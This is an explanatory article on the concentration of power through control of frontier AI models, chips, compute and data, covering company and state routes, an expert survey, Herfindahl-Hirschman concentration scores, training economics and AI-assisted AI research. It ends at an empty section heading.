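# Concentration of power through control of the strongest AI models, chips and data

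## What are the two worries about AI and power?

AI-driven power concentration means that fewer people make decisions that bind many others, with weaker checks on them, because they control the strongest AI systems or the things those systems need. There are two main worries. The first is that a handful of companies will keep the best models for themselves and become more powerful than anyone who might restrain them. The second is that a government will take control of the chips, the data and the developers, usually in the name of national security. Grey and Segerie (2025) also distinguish corporate from state control in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, and expect individuals to lose their say in much the same way under either. Both worries now appear in arguments for pausing AI development.

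### What there is to control

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is made up of a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers start with more or less random weights and train the model on huge amounts of text, code and images, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make its predictions a little better. The final weights contain what the model has learned.

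Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, data centres that draw as much electricity as a small city, a large share of the public internet as training data, and some of the few researchers who have done it before. It also takes a lot of money. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Rose Hadshar for the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that Grok-4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $480 million to train, a record at the time.

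The finished model is a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it, retrain it and remove restrictions its makers built in. Most users never have a copy. They send questions over the internet to the company's computers, and the company can change the answers, raise the price or close their accounts. Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the file.

Model weights are useless without chips, though, so the owner of the data centre also has some control over the model. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) considers undemocratic countries that host large data centres, often for companies from democracies. (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.) Such a government could in principle seize the data centres and use the AI inside for its own purposes. It could then run frontier AI at large scale, but seizing them would not give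 it the ability to build a better model.

### The company route and the state route

The company route starts when a firm trains a model that does AI research about as well as its own staff, uses the full version internally, and sells the public a weaker one. If the better model helps build the next one, the firm's lead grows. 80,000 Hours gives a fictional example set in 2032, in which the president wants to block a merger between a US firm, Apex AI, and a rival. The merger would give the combined firm 60% of the compute that trains and runs US AI systems. The government's economic forecasts, which come from AI built on Apex's technology, predict collapse if the merger fails. Voters ask their personal AI advisers, mostly cheaper versions of the two firms' models, and hear that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal to block the merger quietly fails, without any break-in or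 violence.

The state route starts with fear, usually of another state. Companies now have the most advanced AI, but Hadshar expects governments to want more control as the systems grow more consequential, and possibly to merge all development into a single project. Unlike companies, governments can license exports, classify research and prosecute people who refuse to cooperate. In the Apex story, Chinese competitors are only months behind in 2029, and the US government responds by putting all US AI development under one classified council of officials and laboratory executives. Three years later the council controls hundreds of millions of AI workers and most of the country's tax base. It decides what AI the military buys and how income is distributed, while ordinary people get weaker consumer products.

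Apex holds three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems, so the story contains both routes. A real case probably would too, since a government needs a company's engineers and a company needs its government to permit what it is doing, or at least not to notice. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) names two routes as the largest: an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and an elected head of government teaming up with a leading AI company.

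### Market share, influence and power without checks

People who argue about AI and power often fail to distinguish between a large market share, political influence, and power that nobody can check or remove.

Market share measures sales, so a company can have a large share without full control over who buys its products. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, but the US government can still forbid Nvidia to sell a given chip to a given country.

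Political influence depends on access to officials. On September 29, 2026, AI executives, including Amodei, met President Trump at the White House. A photograph in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) shows them standing by as he briefed the press afterward. Few industries get that kind of access. But this influence works through officials who can still say no and whom voters can replace.

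Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, offers a usable test for power that escapes such limits. The test has three questions about any attempt to gain or use power. Did the actor use methods that people widely recognise as fair, such as building a better product or winning an election? Can elections, courts, the press or an oversight body still hold the actor to account afterwards? Did the actor work in the open? A firm that wins customers on quality passes, while one that hides a product's risks from regulators to gain an advantage fails, however small its market share. Critics writing in Lawfare object that Anthropic overstates the document's legitimacy and plays down where the power to shape AI behaviour really lies. That is a fair complaint about a company writing its own rules, but the three questions are still sensible.

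Revenue pays for lobbying, and enough lobbying can weaken a regulator. But chip sales figures alone are not evidence of unaccountable rule, and anyone who argues from one to the other has to explain how the first leads to the second.

### A definition of the extreme case

Stead and Hobbs begin from the sociologist Max Weber and take power to be an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Their extreme case needs three conditions together:

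- AI enables one actor, or a small group, to acquire the power. It can be economic, political, military or epistemic, the last meaning control over what people know and believe.
- The actor uses that power to "severely disempower a majority of people".
- The result becomes "structurally entrenched", so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

A developer could gain this power without keeping its model secret. For example, it could make its AI widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit.

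This definition leaves out a lot, some of it on purpose. Stead and Hobbs acknowledge that monopolies, repressive regimes and severe inequality already do great harm, but these do not automatically count as extreme. A junta that used AI to take over a country and fell five years later would fail the third condition. An all-powerful group that left everyone else alone would fail the second, although many people would object to its having such power at all. It is also unclear which majority the definition refers to, since a regime that oppressed its own 50 million citizens forever would leave most of humanity untouched.

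A strict definition is useful because it stops people from treating every antitrust case as a sign that self-government is ending. But entrenchment is hard to establish, because nobody can confirm that an arrangement is irreversible until attempts to reverse it have failed. In practice, anyone applying the definition has to predict whether such attempts would fail.

### What 272 experts thought

One survey of expert opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used a much looser definition. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the others answered and why. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or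 three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk.

The participants considered 24 risks. For each risk they said they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. "Power centralization" meant an AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI, leading to unfairly shared benefits and more inequality. This definition does not require majority control or entrenchment, so a few very rich AI companies would be enough to meet it.

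The five risks with the highest average severity were these:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Same, with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

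Power centralization came fourth, but the top four are so close that their order means little. In the last two columns, racing between developers starts at a slightly lower chance of catastrophe than power centralization and falls much further once someone makes an effort to reduce it. The experts apparently think ordinary policy does less about concentrated power than about racing. One of them called concentrated power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because those who develop AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits. In a separate question, all participants, whatever their field, chose the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization came second with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8%.

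The 18% is the estimated chance of a catastrophe, which could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or something like a worldwide collapse of democracy, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of a dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these outcomes may not be equally bad. Their 95% interval runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. Only 80 of the 272 respondents claimed expertise in this risk, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and this risk has no historical record to calibrate against. Despite these limitations, the survey still shows that people who study AI risks for a living rank concentrated power roughly alongside AI-enabled weapons.

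### Who holds these worries

Competition economists start with the power of companies, and usually worry about high prices, few suppliers and barriers to newcomers. The economist Daron Acemoglu, on whose work Saeri and colleagues draw, argues that leading firms also steer the direction of the technology, so market forces alone are unlikely to repair the damage to competition, jobs or political debate.

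Civil liberties groups have long campaigned against mass surveillance, so they worry about governments gaining too much power through AI. They fear that a government could use AI to read everyone's communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, a danger Amodei also describes. Companies raise a civil liberties problem too, because users may have no recourse against them. *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* criticizes Anthropic for promising that Claude will have good intentions while giving users no way to object when those intentions fail. The paper comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions on users' posts.

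The subject is newer among AI safety researchers. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another, and worries that AI which speeds up AI research could widen the gap. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem. She also gives reasons why it may never arise: the feedback from using AI to speed up AI research could be weak, and voters, courts and the press will fight to keep the power they have. She points to a recurring difficulty in the debate: stricter government oversight of AI companies makes a power grab by a company harder, but may make one by government officials easier.

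The worry also extends to the people who run the companies. Amodei said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident", as Fortune (2026) reported. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, voiced a similar fear in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. Amodei's essay ranks the possible culprits, with the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies last. He admits that this is awkward for him to write. He puts companies last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. That is a decent reason, though the head of an AI company could be expected to choose this order anyway. Company leaders acting alone are also the smaller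 danger according to nonplus, because their own government can see an attempt coming and has the means to stop it.

### When the AI does as it is told

Much public fear of AI concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Power concentration is a different danger, because it can happen while the AI does exactly what its owner wants. Grey and Segerie distinguish misalignment from misuse, where the system may work as designed and the harm comes from the person using it. They classify power concentration separately, as a systemic risk, because it can also build up from many ordinary decisions without anyone planning it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also treats human misuse as a separate path to disaster that can begin with a system working as intended.

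The forecast by nonplus illustrates that a few people could seize power with AI even if it never disobeys them. The forecast assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably obeys whoever controls it. On those assumptions, it puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, with about 8% coming from routes that involve only company leaders. These are largely gut estimates with wide ranges, and other people's estimates will differ. But assuming obedience does not reduce the risk to zero, and may well increase it. 80,000 Hours argues that people who distrust their AI will deploy less of it, and that a would-be ruler may hesitate to attempt a takeover with a system that could turn on them, a hesitation that reliable AI would remove.

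Keeping humans in charge of AI does not by itself prevent concentration of power, since the same dozen people could still make nearly all of a society's decisions. Castro reported that in November 2026 Amodei rejected as absurd the suggestion that he wanted people to "surrender human free will" to AI, and insisted that AI stay subject to democratic processes. His point about democratic processes is the one that bears on concentration of power.

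The two dangers overlap. Hadshar limits her profile to power held by humans, but she sees no clear boundary between the two dangers and expects many scenarios to involve some of both. Some remedies also apply to both. An audit for hidden objectives in a model could expose a goal that emerged by accident in training or a loyalty that an executive had put there on purpose.

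## How concentrated are models, chips and data today?

Both routes depend on controlling models, chips or data, so it matters how many companies and countries control each of them now. Competition authorities usually measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To calculate it, take every firm's percentage share of a market, square each share, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

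Suppose three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market. Squaring their shares gives 2,500, 900 and 400, which add up to an HHI of 3,800. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so the firm with half the market accounts for about two-thirds of the score. A market with only one firm scores 10,000, the maximum. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 2.6 in this example.

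US agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. A market split equally among five firms has an index of 2,000, and one split equally among six has an index of 1,667. The agencies' 2010 guidelines set the threshold higher, at 2,500.

### From models to minerals

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the steps of AI production on this scale, from the finished model back to the metals in the chips. The scores are as of July 2026. The last column is 10,000 divided by the score.

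| Step | Who leads | HHI | Equal-sized players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | A dozen providers, the largest with 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies with 63% between them | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Three companies with 74% between them | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, with all of it | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
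| Gallium production | China, 99% | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast memory placed right beside the processor. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, does nearly all of it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits. Gallium is a metal that refineries recover as a by-product of processing aluminium ore. For a few steps, there is a figure for the leading share but no Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration. For example, factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced processors.

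The scores are underestimates because Akimitsu squares only the shares that a source reports separately and leaves out the small remainder. For example, TSMC's 90% share alone gives 8,100, but the score would be 8,200 if a single rival held the other 10%.

Akimitsu's main conclusion is that people argue most about the least concentrated part of the industry. Competition law also works best there. An American merger review can stop two cloud companies from combining, but it can't create a second ASML or open a gallium refinery outside China, so governments use export controls and subsidies instead.

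The rise in scores across the table is less neat than it looks, because the score for model use measures concentration among companies, while the score for gallium measures concentration among countries. The gallium score would be 9,804 whether China had one producer or fifty competing ones.

Unlike an ordinary monopoly, a near-monopoly on gallium threatens chipmakers more with a supply cut-off than with high prices. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a 10% rise in its price would add only about 0.01% to that cost, but a chipmaker that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip at all.

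### What the usage score misses

The low score for models rests on weak evidence. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. The people who use it are, more or less by definition, people who like to shop around. Someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone never appears in its figures, and OpenAI serves around one billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that estimates how much computing power exists for AI and who controls it.)

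A country's share of activity on OpenRouter can be a misleading guide to its share of AI revenue. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity on the platform and American developers 33%. Yet *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. These figures can both be right because a cheap model can handle many requests and bring in little money.

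Neither figure shows who has the strongest model. Developers choose models on price and speed as well as ability, and for most jobs they don't need the best one. If a company kept its best model for its own staff, that model would have no usage share. The score of 1,150 is decent evidence that customers have a choice of suppliers for everyday work, but almost no evidence about whether one company is pulling ahead.

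### Counting countries instead of companies

Akimitsu also counted frontier models by who released them, using Epoch AI's database. By company, the HHI was around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers with equal shares. By the developers' country, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. Frontier development therefore looks highly concentrated if the concern is power held by states, but not if it is power held by companies.

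The 2026 figure is uncertain because it covers only the 23 models released up to July. Sixteen models from one country, six from another and one from a third would produce exactly that score. If two of the sixteen came from the second country instead, the score would drop to about 4,930.

A score around 5,000 corresponds to two equal players. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models and American ones released 68. The high score therefore reflects two close rivals and almost nobody else, rather than one dominant country. A count of releases also doesn't measure how good each model is.

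### Who designs the chips and who owns them

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Akimitsu puts the leading firm's market share at 86%, close to the 83% by value that Stead and Hobbs report for early 2026. With an 86% share for one firm, chip design would score at least 7,396 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of firms' market shares.

Nvidia's most serious competition comes from its own customers. Google and Amazon both have their own AI chips (Google's are called TPUs). Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, is far behind Nvidia because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied these two gaps in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and found that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

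Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. To add up different chips, researchers convert them into equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Most of that compute comes from TPUs, which Google designs itself.

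OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the list of big owners because they rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI gets it mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google is therefore one of Anthropic's main suppliers as well as its competitor. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now also rents some of its data centre capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google.

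If the question is who could train the next frontier model, the compute each developer actually uses is probably a better guide than ownership. Epoch AI estimates these amounts for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
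| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

If these five were the whole market, the HHI would be about 2,200, nearly double the score for model use and above the 1,800 threshold. This somewhat overstates concentration because it leaves out every Chinese developer and all the smaller ones. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much to say with confidence which ranked first.

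The five together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, or around 30% of the world total if Google's 5 million is a quarter of it. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, advertising and other companies' cloud services. This matters for the risk of a single winner because the owners of those chips could still supply a new competitor if they wanted to. The leading labs could also grow a lot just by outbidding everyone else for them.

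### American and Chinese shares of compute

A widely repeated estimate is that the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use it in *Sovereign by necessity?* to argue that nearly every other country depends on decisions made in those two. They took the number from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS cites Epoch AI data from June 2025 on clusters of AI chips, so both publications rely on the same dataset, which is well over a year old. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, splits the same total into 75% for the US and 15% for China.

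Epoch AI published a newer estimate in October 2026, based on customs records. Almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, which makes them easier to trace. Epoch AI found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The combined 82% is lower than the older figure, but this doesn't show that other countries have caught up, because the older figure covered the clusters researchers knew about and the newer one tracks chip deliveries. The American lead still seems to be growing. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026.

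China's share depends heavily on what one counts. According to 何, it has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are less powerful. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put data centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States, which would give China more than two-fifths of the US capacity. But gigawatts measure how much power the buildings can draw, not how much computing their chips can do. The same analysts found that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

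All of these numbers probably leave out some Chinese compute. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds because the data cover so few of China's systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute, which implies a national total of around 2 million, less than half of what Google owns.

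*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite images and used their cooling capacity to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then assumed that each building was filled with the Huawei chips on sale a few months before it opened. This gave about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval: 36,000 to 141,000). By this estimate, Horinger has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even at the top of the interval, it would have only about an eighth.

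The Horinger comparison covers only one pair of buildings. Based on customs data, China's national share is about a seventh of America's, twice what that comparison suggests. But Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. If a frontier training run needs a great deal of compute in one place, the size of the largest site matters as well as the national total.

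Everyone else has very little, and much of what they are building depends on American suppliers. CNAS tracks 185 government-backed projects meant to give countries their own AI. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, usually one that includes an American company. A country that builds its own data centre no longer depends on an American cloud company, but it still needs American chips.

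### Who holds the data

No comparable index exists for data. Akimitsu lists data among the ingredients of a trained model but gives it no score. Scoring it would be hard because an HHI needs shares of a fixed total. Chips can be divided this way because each chip is in only one company's data centre, but ten companies can each hold a complete copy of Wikipedia.

Text on the open web is the least exclusive kind of data. Any company with enough storage can collect it, and Common Crawl, a nonprofit, gives away copies of billions of pages. According to CNAS, a government-backed project led by SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, trained a model on about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of words) from web pages, code, books and Korean documents. A company outside the United States and China could evidently gather that much text, though it still used Nvidia chips to train the model.

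Newspapers, book publishers, scientific journals and online forums own archives that developers may have to pay for. In 2024, for example, Google licensed Reddit's posts and OpenAI licensed content from News Corp's newspapers. Companies announce some of these deals but rarely disclose the terms, so outsiders usually don't know whether the seller may license the same archive to a competitor. That makes it hard to tell whether licensing concentrates data or spreads it.

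Conversations with AI systems are much more exclusive, because they sit on the servers of whoever runs the service and competitors can't collect them from the web. They show what people want and where the model fails them. OpenAI has about a billion users, which gives it an enormous supply. In China, the largest supply may belong to ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues. User numbers are the best public measure of who holds this data, but a poor one, because they don't show how much each person writes, how much the company keeps, or how much it may use for training.

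Governments hold tax files, health records, court documents and other data that companies can't get without permission. Few governments seem to be organising this data for AI on any scale. National training datasets, data-sharing platforms and other data projects make up 9% of the projects in the CNAS index, while data centres and other infrastructure make up 59%. The data projects include India's AIKosha and the European Union's shared language data space. Keeping records in the country doesn't guarantee that a government controls the machines that process them. Abu Dhabi wants to keep its sensitive government data inside the emirate, but it plans to process government work on a cloud that Oracle operates with Nvidia chips.

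### When a high score means power

Economists have long warned against inferring a firm's power from a concentration score alone. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro, who argued in 2019 that a firm may have a large share because it performs better, and that what matters is why concentration rose. A large share also gives a seller little power to raise prices if new firms can enter easily or if the buyers are powerful themselves. Nvidia, for example, has a huge share of the AI chip market, but five companies own most of the world's AI compute and have more bargaining power than a small laboratory. At least two of them can use their own chips.

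The score also depends on how broadly one defines the market, since too broad a definition hides bottlenecks and too narrow a one makes companies look like monopolies when buyers have alternatives. Akimitsu responds that buyers have few or no substitutes at each of the most concentrated steps. This is convincing for lithography, where a chipmaker that ASML turns away can't buy the same machine from anyone else.

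It is less convincing for gallium, despite the almost perfect score. Gallium is not scarce, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced it until cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina, which contains gallium, but recover almost none of it. They could add recovery equipment without opening new mines, and Akimitsu cites research that puts the potential supply from existing ore processing worldwide at five times current production. China could still do serious damage by cutting off exports before that equipment was running, but how long it controls the supply depends mainly on whether other countries pay for the equipment.

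## Why might only a few firms be able to build the strongest models?

A frontier model costs a great deal to create but comparatively little to run for each additional customer. Korinek and Vipra base most of their economic case in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) on that difference. Their first draft, from September 2023, described OpenAI as well ahead of everyone else with GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra described competition as fierce. Their argument is about how these costs could shape the market later.

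### One model, many customers

Pre-training, the long first stage of training, is a fixed cost. The company pays all of it before the model has any customers, and the amount is the same whether the model ends up with a thousand users or a billion. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a particular job such as answering medical questions, adds a smaller fixed cost for each job. After that, the company pays a small amount for the computing needed to produce each answer.

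Suppose training a model costs $1 billion. A firm with 100 million users has to recover $10 from each of them, and a firm with 10 million users has to recover $100. If running the model for a year costs another $20 per user, the large firm breaks even at $30 per user and the small one at $120. The small firm can't match the large firm's price without losing money. Economists call the large firm's lower cost per user an economy of scale.

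The example assumes that both firms need an equally good model, sell to similar people and have the same time to earn the money back. But a small firm can train a cheaper model that is good enough for most work, or find customers who pay more. Ten thousand businesses paying $100,000 each would also cover $1 billion. Running costs aren't always small, since an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question. Scale doesn't guarantee a profit either. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, based on accounts that reached the press.

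Developers can also benefit from economies of scope, which come from selling different things made with the same model. One model can edit a letter, find a mistake in computer code and plan a holiday. A company that sells all three services spreads the training cost over three businesses. A travel company would have to recover it from holidays alone, so it will normally rent somebody else's model.

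### How many firms can afford to stay

Korinek and Vipra argue that as the cost of the frontier rises, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. In the simplest version, the number of survivors is

N = Π ÷ F, rounded down

where Π is the yearly operating profit of the whole market, after the cost of running models but before the cost of developing new ones, and F is what each firm must spend per year to stay at the frontier.

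The number of firms that can survive at the frontier falls when the cost of staying there grows faster than the total operating profit they share. If firms split an operating profit of $60 billion equally and each must spend $10 billion, six can survive. If the cost doubles to $20 billion and the profit rises by half to $90 billion, only four can survive, because $90 billion divided by $20 billion is 4.5.

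Several assumptions here are doing a lot of work:

- Firms rarely split a market equally. If one firm takes half of the $60 billion, the other half supports only three more, which makes four instead of six.
- Competition changes the total. If six firms undercut one another until the profit drops to $40 billion, two of them have to leave. Korinek and Vipra note that prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models.
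- Some firms have other money. Google and Meta can pay for models out of advertising, and investors can cover a start-up's losses for years.
- Followers may not have to spend as much as leaders, because they can copy.

So the formula can err in either direction, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether costs or profits will grow faster. Recent figures suggest that profits, or at least revenue, will. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that a frontier training run will cost about $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion in 2030. That scenario assumes that developers use 2.5 times as much computing each year while its price falls by 25%, so the cost of a run grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year. If a shortage of memory chips means the price falls by only 10% a year, the 2030 figure rises to $38 billion.

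Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than that, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that growth then slowed to 45% over three months. At that pace, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

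One successful company's revenue is a poor measure of the whole industry's profit, though, and developers pay for more than training runs. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A newcomer can start with less, but it needs investors who believe it might eventually match that.

### Data, staff and suppliers

Companies can use people's conversations with a model to improve it, and a better model attracts more people. Search engines and social networks grew partly in this way. Korinek and Vipra think the effect is weaker for AI models, because user data isn't the main source of improvement and a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if extra data quickly becomes less useful. The thousandth tax question probably improves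 a model more than the millionth. Habit may protect the leaders better than data does, since people who have settled on one assistant often don't bother to try another.

Skilled staff are hard to get because few people have trained a frontier model and learning how takes years. These experts want to work where there are chips and other experts, so a newcomer usually has to hire them away from a leading firm and pay extra. The universities that would train more of them are also losing people to industry. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022.

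Money and staff problems can combine. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the employees of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that these start-ups had realised how few firms the market could support.

Developers also depend on cloud companies, which own the chips. In a typical deal, a cloud company invests in a developer, which spends much of the money renting the cloud company's computers. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud supplier, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to strangle OpenAI while building its own models. That danger has shrunk because OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave,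 but a developer that changes suppliers still has to choose among the few companies with enough chips.

### When AI does AI research

High costs keep out companies without much money, and rich companies could be kept out too, because a better model helps its developer build the next one. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. It lets a lead grow only if further progress doesn't become harder too quickly, but in that case even a rich competitor could fall further behind every year.

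A lead that stays the same length in months can still grow in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, and that open-weight models trail by 4.4 months. On those estimates, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If automated research cut the doubling time to two months and open-weight models stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would be about 4.6.

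Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence that such a loop may be starting. Its *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a published study's results using the study's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared the next steps chosen by Claude and by researchers at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

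Claude was writing 90% of Anthropic's code by October, according to *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026), a report on the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share documents, Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that builds better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its competitors if it fails at this.

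These striking figures are weak evidence of a lasting lead. Code is easier to count than progress, and Anthropic concedes that the amount of code overstates the gain. In a survey, 130 employees estimated their own speed-up at about four times, but the company thinks the true figure is somewhat lower. Anthropic also used ratings from its own models to arrive at the 26%, and it published most of this while it was preparing to sell shares.

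People and chips also limit the speed-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the job takes 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 of the original time, which is a little over five times faster. Even if the AI's part took no time, the job would be only ten times faster. Large experiments also need chips, and writing code faster doesn't make more chips available.

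The main limitation of the figures is that they cover only Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google get the same help from their own models, all three speed up and their order may not change. For a lead to last, the leader has to get more out of AI research than its followers do, and only a comparison between companies could show that. The limited comparative evidence for 2026 points the other way. Mowshowitz describes the third quarter, in the middle of this period, as a rough patch for Anthropic, when its models lost ground to OpenAI's in practical use.

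### What lets other firms in

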